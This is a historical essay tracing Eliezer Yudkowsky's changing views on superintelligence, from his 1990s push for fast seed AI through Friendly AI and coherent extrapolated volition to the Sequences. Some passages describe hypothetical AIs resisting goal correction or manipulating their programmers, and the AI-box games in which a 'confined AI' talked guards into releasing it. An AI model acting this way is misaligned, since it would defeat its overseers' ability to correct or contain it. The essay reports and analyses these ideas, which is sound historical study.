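# Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings from SL4 to Arbital and after: how his positions changed

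## The catalogue and the writings of 1996 to 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher best known for warning that a machine much smarter than people could wipe them out. But in the late 1990s he wanted such a machine, a superintelligence, to be built as soon as possible, and he expected it to work out for itself which goals were worth having.

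Yudkowsky's first readers were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to go beyond human limits, and he reached them through mailing lists. One of these, SL4, opened on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how advanced a future a person can contemplate calmly. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). The nonprofit took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. In these writings, "Singularity" means the creation of intelligence greater than human. He favoured reaching it through a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly improves its own design. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it that happens too fast for people to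 respond.

### What a dated list can settle

Timelines Wiki, a site of chronologies begun by Issa Rice, has a list of Yudkowsky's publications by date, called "the catalogue" here. The dates given here for the early writings come from two other lists on the wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and *Timeline of the rationality community*. The two agree on the first essay, SL4's first email and the founding of the Institute in July 2000.

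Dates of this kind still need checking. LessWrong's short profile, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, gives 2001 as the year he co-founded the Institute. The MIRI timeline lists "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under June 2023, but it appeared a year earlier.

A dated list of Yudkowsky's works can show which texts came before which events, and how long he held a position before replacing it. It is a poor guide to what a text contained on its listed date, because he kept rewriting his web pages. The surviving copies of his two manifestos of 1 January 2000 include revisions from April 2001, and one discusses ideas he did not have when he first posted it. In the comments under a 2011 list of his works, one reader asked why an essay from 1996 mentions an institute founded in 2000. Another replied that the earliest copy he could find dated from after the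 founding.

The choice of which posts to list also matters. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, which covers another regular on these lists, mainly counts posts that open a thread, and its compiler concedes that this probably misses substantive replies. The same rule would probably miss some of the young Yudkowsky's most telling concessions, which he made in replies.

Luke Muehlhauser compiled the 2011 list, *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, two months before he became the Institute's executive director. Muehlhauser (2011) warned that, to his knowledge, everything on AI from before 2006 was obsolete. That is reasonable advice on what to believe about AI, but the old texts are still worth reading to see how Yudkowsky's views changed.

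### Why soon

Yudkowsky started from a paragraph by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist, who had tried to extrapolate technology and found that the method failed once minds smarter than his own entered the story. In a later post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled that when he read this, he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, on 18 November 1996, he published "Staring into the Singularity" at the age of seventeen.

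In *Sites*, the notice that announced the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) summed it up by saying that beings smarter than humans are utterly incomprehensible, that discussing life after the Singularity is therefore futile, and that the "Interim Meaning of Life" is to get there as fast as possible. It seems odd to hurry towards something nobody can say anything about, and in much of what he wrote over the next three years he tried to explain why people should.

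The essay also had an argument about speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that computers do the work. The first doubling after machines match people takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, at which point the speed is, on paper, infinite. The argument makes the large assumption that designing faster chips takes only thought, without factories, experiments or waiting.

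By September 1998 Yudkowsky had released "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design for a seed AI that was 210 kilobytes long and about half finished. On the same evening he released a companion piece about its consequences, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). *Singularity Analysis* responds to an objection from Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who was sure that human-level AI would come but saw no reason for it to surpass human level immediately. Yudkowsky considered this the best objection anyone had raised.

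His answer relates power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the available computing, which is fixed in the short run. Efficiency is how much intelligence a program gets out of that power. A more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again. The outcome depends on how much each round returns. In notation he did not use, suppose each added unit of intelligence leads to k further units. If k stays below 1, the gains add up to a finite total and the AI stalls, which he called a bottleneck. If k is 1 or more, the process sustains itself, and he called the point where this begins the Transcend Point.

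He guessed that the serious bottleneck would come early, when a program can tune its parts but cannot understand its own architecture. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that discovered its own rules of thumb, was known to have a similar weakness, since it could not program itself for new domains. He thought an AI that got past that stage would combine human understanding with machine speed. He compared it to a fusion of Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, in which Kasparov could wonder about a move and have a million positions searched before he finished the thought.

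He then made a good argument on More's behalf, that all humans operate at pretty much the same level of intelligence, and perhaps that level marks a barrier any mind runs into. His own reply was that people do not design their own brains. A process fixed in the genes wires them, so the human plateau is where evolution stopped, which is no evidence of where self-redesign would stop. This removes one reason to expect a stall, but it gives no positive reason to think k is above 1. He subtitled the piece "A Series of Educated Guesses" and allowed that a seed AI might stay at the human level for as long as ten years.

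### The race with nanotechnology

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published two long documents, a strategy and a statement of principles. The second, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), defined a Singularitarian as someone who works to bring about greater-than-human intelligence. In it he argued for haste because humanity could not stay as it was. Given enough time, he thought, somebody would make either a superweapon or a superintelligence, whatever safeguards existed, and people could choose only which came first. He favoured the superintelligence because, unlike a weapon, it could at least have a conscience. Waiting would also mean more deaths, since by his count 150,000 people died every day, and he hoped a superintelligence would end those deaths along with poverty, cruelty and old age.

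The superweapon he had in mind was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. In his strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) worried less about runaway replicators ("grey goo") than about war with nanoweapons, which he thought more likely to kill people. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war, and that nanoweapons lack them. He expected armed organisations to develop the technology as fast as they could and use it immediately for blackmail or attack. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the stages of this descent and could find no account of them.

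To see what had to beat what, he estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first:

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | even odds by 2010 or earlier (he had previously said 2012) |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Devices linking brain and computer to raise intelligence | 2020 |
| Uploading a human mind into a computer | 2040 |

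On these figures AI would arrive ten years too late. But money and talent could speed up AI research more easily than brain scanning, so AI was the only rival that might still arrive in time. Yudkowsky therefore set a target of a seed AI by 2010, with 2005 "preferable". He said explicitly that 2010 was a deadline, not the most likely date. That is a reasonable defence of the AI figure, but not of the nanotechnology figure, which was a forecast and the basis for the whole timetable. That forecast was wrong, since no nanoweapons had appeared by 2010. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* later counted early predictions of this kind against him.

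Under the Plan, volunteers would write a new programming language, Flare, and an open-source AI architecture, Aicore. Businesses would adopt Aicore because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and the industry that grew up around it would supply the talent and hardware for the real seed AI, called Elisson. Once Elisson took off, it would use a small laboratory in the Institute's basement to develop full nanotechnology, probably in a couple of days. Tiny machines would then spread quietly across the world until there were enough to disable the nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's best guess was that getting started would cost $100,000, or $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. The money would pay for two programmers, including himself.

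In a section of the Principles, Yudkowsky flatly rejected trying to stop nanotechnology, despite its dangers. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, that anyone who persuaded a legislature to regulate nanotechnology would soon find the legislature regulating AI too, and that technologists who sabotaged one another's projects would all lose. He also did not trust himself, or anyone else of human-level intelligence, to know which research was safe to suppress; nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for the hardware AI needed. The arguments about rogue states and sabotage would also apply to the worldwide halt to advanced AI that he later called for.

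In a 2008 post, "Raised in Technophilia", he attributed this attitude to his upbringing. The Principles joke that regulators would have suppressed the automobile to protect jobs in the saddle industry, a line he traced in the post to his father. He later wrote that it took him a long time to consider seriously that a technology's dangers might outweigh its benefits. But in the 2000 text he already believed that one technology would probably destroy the world, though he could not accept restraint as the remedy.

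On 1 September 2000, eight months after publishing the Plan, Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete. The Institute now existed, so the chapters on how to found one were no longer needed. The larger reason was that rewriting "Coding a Transhuman AI", whose second version came out in May, had persuaded him that a seed AI might need far fewer resources than he had thought. He now thought a private team could build it in three stages, with no open-source movement and perhaps no AI industry. He kept the old scheme as a fallback. In a post of early 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he added that he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand, and that nanotechnology was moving much faster than he had expected. These revisions changed how he planned to build the AI, but he still saw a deadline and a race, and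 if anything felt both more keenly.

### Goals a smarter mind would find for itself

This haste makes sense only if the resulting AI is worth having. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could give an AI good values and that trying was dangerous, so he did not plan to try.

"Coding a Transhuman AI" describes what he called an Interim Goal System, a way for a machine with no goals to start acting. The argument is that if no goals have value, every choice is worth zero. If some goals have value with probability p, an action is worth p × (its value in that case) + (1 − p) × 0, so the ranking of actions is the same for any p above zero. The machine should therefore act as if some goals have value, and since it does not yet know which, it should first become able to find out. The 1996 slogan about the interim meaning of life is the same reasoning applied to people.

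Yudkowsky then argued that the goals an AI found would displace any that a programmer had put in. *Singularity Analysis* treats questions of morality as questions of truth, and holds that truths survive an increase in intelligence better than errors do. On this view, an imposed goal has no argument behind it, so if the AI doubts it at any stage of rewriting itself, the goal vanishes and does not return. If a goal has reasons behind it, the AI can derive it again at each stage. Yudkowsky gave an 85 per cent chance that reasoned goals become certain to win beyond some level of intelligence, and called it near-certain that they would win in any case. He rated it "very slightly plausible" that an AI might keep whatever goals humans programmed into it, and warned that nobody must try this.

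None of this guaranteed that people would survive. Yudkowsky reduced their fate to three questions: whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether, if so, they would upgrade humans by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and had no idea which were right. He also withdrew an earlier assurance that such beings would be ethical, because he had realised that the ultimate good might be to use humanity for spare parts. The Principles go further and suggest that even a Singularity certain to exterminate everyone might be a goal all humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than dying of old age.

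Other members of the lists objected. In *Re: FAQ Additions*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that posthumans would find their own goals whatever goals they started with, and that he had a formal result to this effect. Bostrom replied, "What?!?" Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), Yudkowsky compared the two views by imagining two AIs of the same design, one with a fixed instruction to maximise joy that it never had to justify, the other with his Interim Goal System.

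The most damaging objection came a month later from Fabulich (1999), a Yale correspondent. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he argued that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" omit a third possibility, that a goal can have value to one agent and none to another. His own goals were real to him and needed no fact about the universe to support them. If he is right, the calculation with p can still be done, but there may be no single answer for every intelligent mind to converge on.

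Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered within hours that the published section was out of date and that he had separated the scheme from objective morality. He said the AI need only assume that one option is "most correct", and that Fabulich was welcome to add "to the AI" after that phrase. He presented this as a clarification, but it removes nearly everything that made the scheme reassuring, because an option that is most correct to the AI may be of no use to anybody else.

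In 2008 he revisited these years in a series of autobiographical posts. In "My Childhood Death Spiral" he described how his admiration for intelligence had reinforced itself until morality, too, seemed to follow from being smart. "My Best and Worst Mistake" adds that he had deliberately refused to define intelligence. "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" reconstructs his argument that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence will find it, and if it has none, nothing is lost by building one. He traced the error to treating morality as a mystery. The reconstruction closely matches his texts from 1998 and 1999. But he wrote these posts as lessons in how clever people fool themselves, and they make his younger self sound more certain of a good outcome than he was by 1998.

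The old texts also show that Yudkowsky's position changed earlier and more gradually than a single moment of disillusion would suggest. In September 2000, in a reply titled *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, he wrote that, unlike two years before, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there turned out to be no meaning of life. He still expected the interim goals to emerge in one form or another. But someone would have to choose the default goals, and within seven months he had a draft of "Creating Friendly AI", a book-length attempt to explain how.

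## Friendly AI and extrapolated volition, 2001 to 2004

In September 2000 Yudkowsky announced that he was taking a break from "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write a small companion paper about goals, which took him eight months. He circulated a draft on 18 April 2001 and reported in the announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), that it was more than twice as long as the rest of the parent document. The finished version followed on 15 June.

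*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that can make real-world plans, benefits people and does not harm them, no matter how far it surpasses human ability. Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that rely on the machine being stupid or misinformed, because they would fail once it became clever enough. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could confine it by force. Staying friendly would therefore have to be one of the AI's own goals. (In games in 2002 and 2005, he played a confined AI and persuaded some of the people guarding it to let it out.) He took it as nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, and most of the book is about how an AI could come to correct mistakes in its own goals.

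### Goals as guesses

The design starts from the difference between a supergoal, which an AI pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it pursues because it expects the subgoal to lead to something else. If the AI values the results of doing A at 23.75 and the results of not doing A at 8.94, then A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If new evidence lowers that chance, the subgoal automatically loses value.

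By contrast, an AI with fixed supergoals that it is certain of has a motive to resist correction, even if nobody gave it any desire for power or survival. If it has three supergoals and lets its programmers delete the third, its future self will pursue only two of its present goals. Judged by the goals it has now, stopping the programmers is better because its future self will then pursue all three.

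Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its written goals as an uncertain description of something outside itself, and its programmers' statements as evidence about that thing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI is 80 per cent sure an act is Friendly, and that a programmer objects to 90 per cent of unFriendly acts and 10 per cent of Friendly ones. Out of 100 such acts, the programmer would object to 8 of the 80 Friendly ones and 18 of the 20 unFriendly ones. If the programmer objects to this act, the chance that it is Friendly falls to 8/26, or about 31 per cent.

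In Yudkowsky's own example, the programmer is far more reliable and condemns a Friendly act only once in ten thousand times. A single objection then lowers the AI's confidence that the act is Friendly from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Silence raises it from 90 per cent to about 95, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad acts.

The uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. The AI cannot identify what the description is missing, but it can predict that cutting itself off from its programmers would make it less likely to find out.

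Attaching probabilities to goals is not enough for this. If "Friendly" only means whatever signal changes those probabilities, the AI can take control of the signal. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with four versions of a scene in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI has fixed goals and ignores his protests. The second aims to make him satisfied with its goals, so it prepares to rewire his brain. The third accepts his correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth has been wrong before and judges that a ten-second delay would do little harm, so it asks him first.

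### Correcting the programmers

Such an AI will eventually ask how its programmers know what is Friendly. Yudkowsky proposed giving it the causes of their moral judgements, which he called "shapers", as well as the judgements themselves. For example, most people would reject a proposal that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much. They would reject it because they believe in moral equality, and that belief rests on a habit of demanding a reason before treating one person differently from another.

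An AI that understood the shapers could catch its teachers' errors. If a programmer called an act moral by applying a sound principle to a false belief, the AI could keep the principle, correct the belief and judge the act again. An "anchor" marks a judgement whose reasons the programmer cannot fully explain. The AI would look for those reasons itself, and would not immediately reject her conclusion if her argument for it turned out to be bad.

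"Causal validity semantics" applies the same idea to the whole machine. The AI sees its code as the end of a chain that runs from human intentions through a design to keystrokes. A typo, a bug or a bad theory of goals is an outside interference with that chain, and the AI should try to restore what would have happened without it. Yudkowsky compared this to typing "friendly", finding a stray q after the r, and deleting it. An AI that learns that one of its goals came from a programmer's error can discount that goal, even though it is in the code. If the programmers decide that the entire design was a mistake, the AI should be able to agree and rewrite itself as they ought to have written it.

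The rule behind this is that an effect cannot have more validity than its cause. Yudkowsky noticed that the rule has no starting point, since there were no valid causes shortly after the Big Bang. His solution was to let the AI's whole network of principles judge each part of itself, though he admitted to being "slightly shaky" on the details.

Trusting the programmers raises a similar problem, because the AI learns from them that they are reliable. If it has independent grounds to think there is a 0.2 per cent chance that they are deluded, nothing they say can raise its confidence in them above 99.8 per cent. If it catches them in a deliberate lie, it may have to discard nearly everything they taught it. Yudkowsky thought this was true of any intelligent mind, and told programmers not to lie or exaggerate.

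Yudkowsky wanted the final standard to rest on what nearly all humans have in common, so that it would not matter who wrote the program. He argued that when everyone's wishes are combined, selfish wishes mostly cancel because each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes reinforce one another. His working standard was volition, which meant fulfilling people's requests and preventing involuntary pain, death and alteration. He thought this would probably lead to a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as the operating system for all the matter in human space and make it impossible to harm anyone without their consent.

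Three years earlier he had expected any sufficiently smart mind to replace human goals with better ones, but now he thought some of the right content had to be there from the start. He still allowed that an objective morality might exist, and he wanted an AI that could cope either way. He also still relied heavily on the machine's wisdom. The finished AI was to have all the structure of a human philosopher, and he named Martin Luther King as the kind of mind he wanted. The book contains no working program and no proof that such a system would settle on good values, and he called its main conclusion "very tentative".

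### Regulation, relinquishment and support

The policy chapter's headings mark regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign. The April draft already had these signs.

Yudkowsky argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build, because researchers need less insight, but doesn't make it any easier to ensure that the AI is Friendly. Delay therefore increases the risk of unFriendly AI, until eventually any good hacker could build an AI, or one could arise by accident. He also thought that success with Friendly AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

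Yudkowsky expected regulators to choose rules that sounded absolute, such as unbreakable versions of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, and thought they would not work. He also thought a court could not check the features that mattered. He argued that a law can make programmers write code that looks modular but cannot make them understand modularity. A review board, in his view, would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and meanwhile it would impose its ideas on all the others.

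Relinquishment, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in 2000, meant agreeing never to develop the technology. Yudkowsky objected to saying that "we" should relinquish it because, as with nanotechnology, he expected a ban to leave the work to people who ignored it. As computers improved, these might eventually include one person in a basement. He suggested that advocates of relinquishment first try persuading the world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He also expected a ban to drive research out of sight and stop ideas about Friendliness from spreading.

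That left selective support, which means choosing the technology one prefers and speeding up its development. This doesn't require a majority, and even the first supporter makes a difference. The Singularity Institute was also taking this approach.

Much of this depends on Friendliness taking little work compared with the rest of the AI. Yudkowsky predicted that even a project rushing towards the Singularity would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on everything else, so careful builders would lose little ground to careless ones. He conceded that this would stop being true with enough computing power, because a project could then evolve an AI by brute force and win by neglecting safety. In that case, he wrote, one would have to hope that every fairly competent project cared about Friendliness. If Friendliness takes a lot of work from the start, careless projects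 have the advantage in the race he wanted to win, and the argument for slowing everyone down becomes much stronger.

### The optimization process

Yudkowsky's next change of mind was about what an AI is. He described it in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008, available on the site Read the Sequences), where he warns that he is unsure of the order of events, or even which year they happened in. His account begins in 2002, when he was writing "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter for a book that came out in 2007. He later saw that he had mostly been writing about how evolution produced human intelligence, though at the time he thought his subject was AI.

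After Yudkowsky put a draft online, a reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether his picture of AI was too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for people to build, because they could not understand it while building it. He later thought this was an excuse, and compared it to the way people who do not understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

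He finally changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In its plot, a physical effect forced a certain outcome, and so also forced whatever earlier events led to it. The effect had no mind and had not evolved. Until then he had thought of intelligence and natural selection as a pair of opposites. With a third example, he saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

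The definition matters because it does not involve wanting. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that links actions to results and a utility function that ranks the results. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer towards different outcomes, and more intelligence would only make it better at reaching them. It makes little sense to ask whether such a process will be wise enough to choose good goals, or will realise that its programmers meant something else, though these questions seem natural if people picture an AI as something with goals.

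He then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". To the extent that the design was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This fits the Interim Goal System, since a machine that never found a final goal would keep gathering the means to pursue one.

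The 2008 account probably makes the break look too abrupt. In it, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2001 he saw Friendly AI as a precaution and did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could fill the universe with paperclips. The essay before it, "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth", describes how he made small concessions without ever admitting that he had been wrong. But "Creating Friendly AI" already describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with copies of its programmer, and it warns that most kinds of unFriendly AI would cause human extinction. Around 2002 or 2003, he seems to have stopped expecting intelligence itself to offer any protection against such outcomes.

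### What Fred would want

By May 2004 Yudkowsky regretted the word "intelligence". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) he kept the term "Friendly AI" but thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He now said the hard part was designing a framework that would not automatically wipe out humanity. The paper leaves that problem aside and discusses what to ask such a process to do if somebody solves it.

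In his first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

Extrapolation corrects more than factual mistakes. Fred may also want to murder Steve because he hates him, while telling himself that he would be protecting others. If Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded, then the murder is not part of his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone. It is what humanity would agree it wanted if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

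Three quantities measure how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is unpredictability. Whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow may depend on things nobody can compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred may reject the banana if he gets it and complain if he does not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At short distance he would readily agree. At medium distance he would need a long education first, and at long distance he would find the answer incomprehensible.

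Coherence is strong agreement between many people's volitions, where those volitions are clear and predictable and no strong disagreement counters them. It depends on how strongly people hold their wishes as well as on how many hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but if we invent weights of 0.1 for each percentage point of the majority and 1 for each point of the minority, the totals are 6 and 10. He also wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it, so the 10 per cent might block the majority without getting what they want.

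Influence is what the AI does based on this agreement. Ruling out a narrow set of futures leaves almost all the others open, while steering humanity into a narrow set closes off almost all the others, so the AI needs less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Agreement at long distance also carries more weight as a reason to prevent something than as a reason to cause it. Suppose humanity's far-future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

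If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. CEV would then fail, and he wanted it to fail visibly and safely.

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky demoted the rules about coherence and influence. He had meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting procedure whose first task was to determine what procedure people would want in its place, and he realised that rules built around compromise could make it too hard to replace. He left both versions in the essay and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Much later, he came to think CEV was too ambitious for a first AI.

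### Objections to CEV

Yudkowsky wanted to count the volitions of everyone alive and give the programmers no extra vote. To defend this, he imagined al-Qaeda members careful enough to build a Friendly AI. He would not want them to write their own morality into it, just as they would not want an American atheist to write in his. Each side would advise the other to extrapolate from all of humanity, so he followed that advice himself.

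The programmers still have power, since somebody has to decide who is included in the first count. Yudkowsky would start with living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would get whatever humans chose to give them. He admitted that leaving the choice to humanity is itself a decision, and that the starting point could shape everything afterwards.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christian Rovner, a reader who worried that a majority could coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed that CEV might let 80 per cent of humanity disenfranchise the other 20. But he replied that somebody would have to write a bill of rights, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also rejected the alternative of extrapolating each person separately. He argued that a collective procedure could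 replace itself with an individual one, but an individual procedure could not change the rules between people. He added that an infant's volition, extrapolated alone, might not even lead to a human adult.

Yudkowsky's main protection was a possible "Last Judge", a person who could only approve or reject the predicted result. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it, and after a bad result they might try a different starting procedure, up to about three times in all. Rovner said he was still uncomfortable. His discomfort was justified, because a veto can stop a bad outcome without giving a minority any rights.

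Yudkowsky had also begun to doubt that consent should always be required. His Sysop of 2001 was supposed to prevent all harm or alteration without consent. In 2004 he told Rovner that he used to rule out even the smallest touch without consent, but was no longer sure, because so much of human nature involves people affecting one another.

Another objection is that people's wishes may never converge. Yudkowsky replied that many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and that extrapolation would reduce all three. He also returned to his laser analogy, arguing that enemies' hatreds cancel while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up. But hatreds cancel only if they have different targets, and a large majority can dislike the same minority. He thought most people wish to be better, but called his evidence for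 this "worthless reasoning".

Samantha Atkins asked whether a rare, wiser group might have a better vision than the majority. Yudkowsky answered that a machine cannot look for the wisest people until someone defines wisdom for it, and that if the programmers do so, they are taking over the world by proxy. He preferred to extrapolate everyone toward their own idea of wisdom. He did not favor the simpler method of asking people what they want and letting them vote or bargain, because he thought their present decisions were too far from what they would want on reflection. He expected direct voting to take over as people grew wiser.

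The least settled objection is that nobody knows how to specify the extrapolation. "Knew more" and "thought faster" are easy to understand when a person is guessing which box holds a diamond, but much less clear when he learns for fifty years, because the order in which he learns things may change who he becomes. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI would need only broad predictions about humanity as a whole, enough for what he called emergency first aid. He also worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, and that avoiding such simulations could bias the results. He told readers to ask him again about that problem in a year.

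Yudkowsky had already seen how much people liked to argue about what CEV would decide. On SL4 he announced that they would have to pay the Institute to do so: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for the time until the Singularity. They could still point out problems with the theory for free.

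## The Sequences and the debate on how fast AI would improve, 2005 to 2009

By 2003 Yudkowsky had a theory of Friendly AI but hardly anyone to help him build such an AI. According to Timelines, he wrote in an update to SL4 on 30 April that year that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book on "the underlying theory and specific human practice of rationality".

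Yudkowsky's book on human reasoning was an indirect way to recruit programmers. He later explained that, after several years of trying to get people involved, he had concluded that they could not follow his advanced arguments without the basics. One of these is scope insensitivity, people's tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for many. Someone unaware of it may not see why a small change in the odds of human extinction matters more than a charity for sick kittens. Yudkowsky could also use himself as an example of faulty reasoning, because he had defended a dangerous plan for years.

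The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote long series of linked essays for it, which became known as the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them as the initial material for LessWrong, and he finished them that April. MIRI published a selection as a book, "Rationality: From AI to Zombies", in 2015.

*Rationality* opens by distinguishing epistemic rationality (finding out what is true) from instrumental rationality (getting what one wants). The ebook's six parts run from evidence and bias, through minds, physics and values, to Yudkowsky's account of his own mistakes. Most of the arguments about AI are in the parts on minds and values.

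### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine being in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother trapped inside. The reader has an Outcome Pump, a device with no mind that contains a tiny time machine and keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs.

The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, the odds are 99 to 1 that a fair coin comes up tails. An outcome's new weight is its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that it doesn't cause a reset.

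The Pump does not take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph, matches it to the mother's body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has a Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain in any future where the user presses it, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can.

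If the user now forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new prohibition rules out one way she could come to harm, and there are always others.

People reject a plan that would kill the mother because they foresee her death, not because they carry a list of prohibitions in their heads. They want her to live, but they also want her to escape without burns or trauma and to stay in touch with her friends. They would sacrifice the family dog to save her, though they would rather not. They may be unsure whether to sacrifice a murderer's life, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Any of these judgements could matter, depending on how the Pump gets her out, and Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

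Yudkowsky expressed his idea of complexity of value in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A program that reproduced all of a person's judgements would be finite, but he thought it would be long, and that nobody could shorten it to "maximise happiness".

The wish sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would hate. Yudkowsky compared this to a mistake by early biologists, who expected selection for small populations to produce animals that limited their own breeding. When experimenters tried this in the laboratory, the animals instead evolved to cannibalize young females.

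One reader later objected that the Pump starts from ordinary probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of rescuing the mother and the gas main has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of throwing her clear. The explosion is then 100,000 times less likely, and it becomes the likelier outcome only if the settings favour it by more than that factor. A user who demands that she be 100 metres away within five seconds will probably get the explosion, while one who allows twenty minutes will probably get the firefighter. The objection is correct, and it means a badly stated wish becomes more dangerous the more strongly the device shifts the probabilities.

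### Leaving out boredom

In "Value is Fragile" (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that getting most of morality right may not be enough. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom. It would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or finding love without caring whether it had done either. He thought a future that did not inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth".

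Yudkowsky argued that a mind could succeed without getting bored, even though endless repetition may look like a poor strategy. He said a machine trying to get the most of something should explore only while it is likely to find a better option, then repeat the best one it has found. Evolution gave humans a desire for novelty for its own sake, and he saw no reason for other minds to share it.

A commenter replied that this holds only for a machine without rivals. Parrots and dogs, which have to learn a lot, suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. The commenter argued that if AIs had to keep competing in a changing world, only those that kept learning would stay powerful. This is a fair reply about boredom, but an AI could be endlessly curious and still have no interest in people.

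The argument may also prove too much. If small differences in values can ruin a future, a future built on one person's considered values could look nearly worthless to someone whose values differ slightly. That would also be a problem for CEV, which relies on people's wishes converging.

### Knowing and caring

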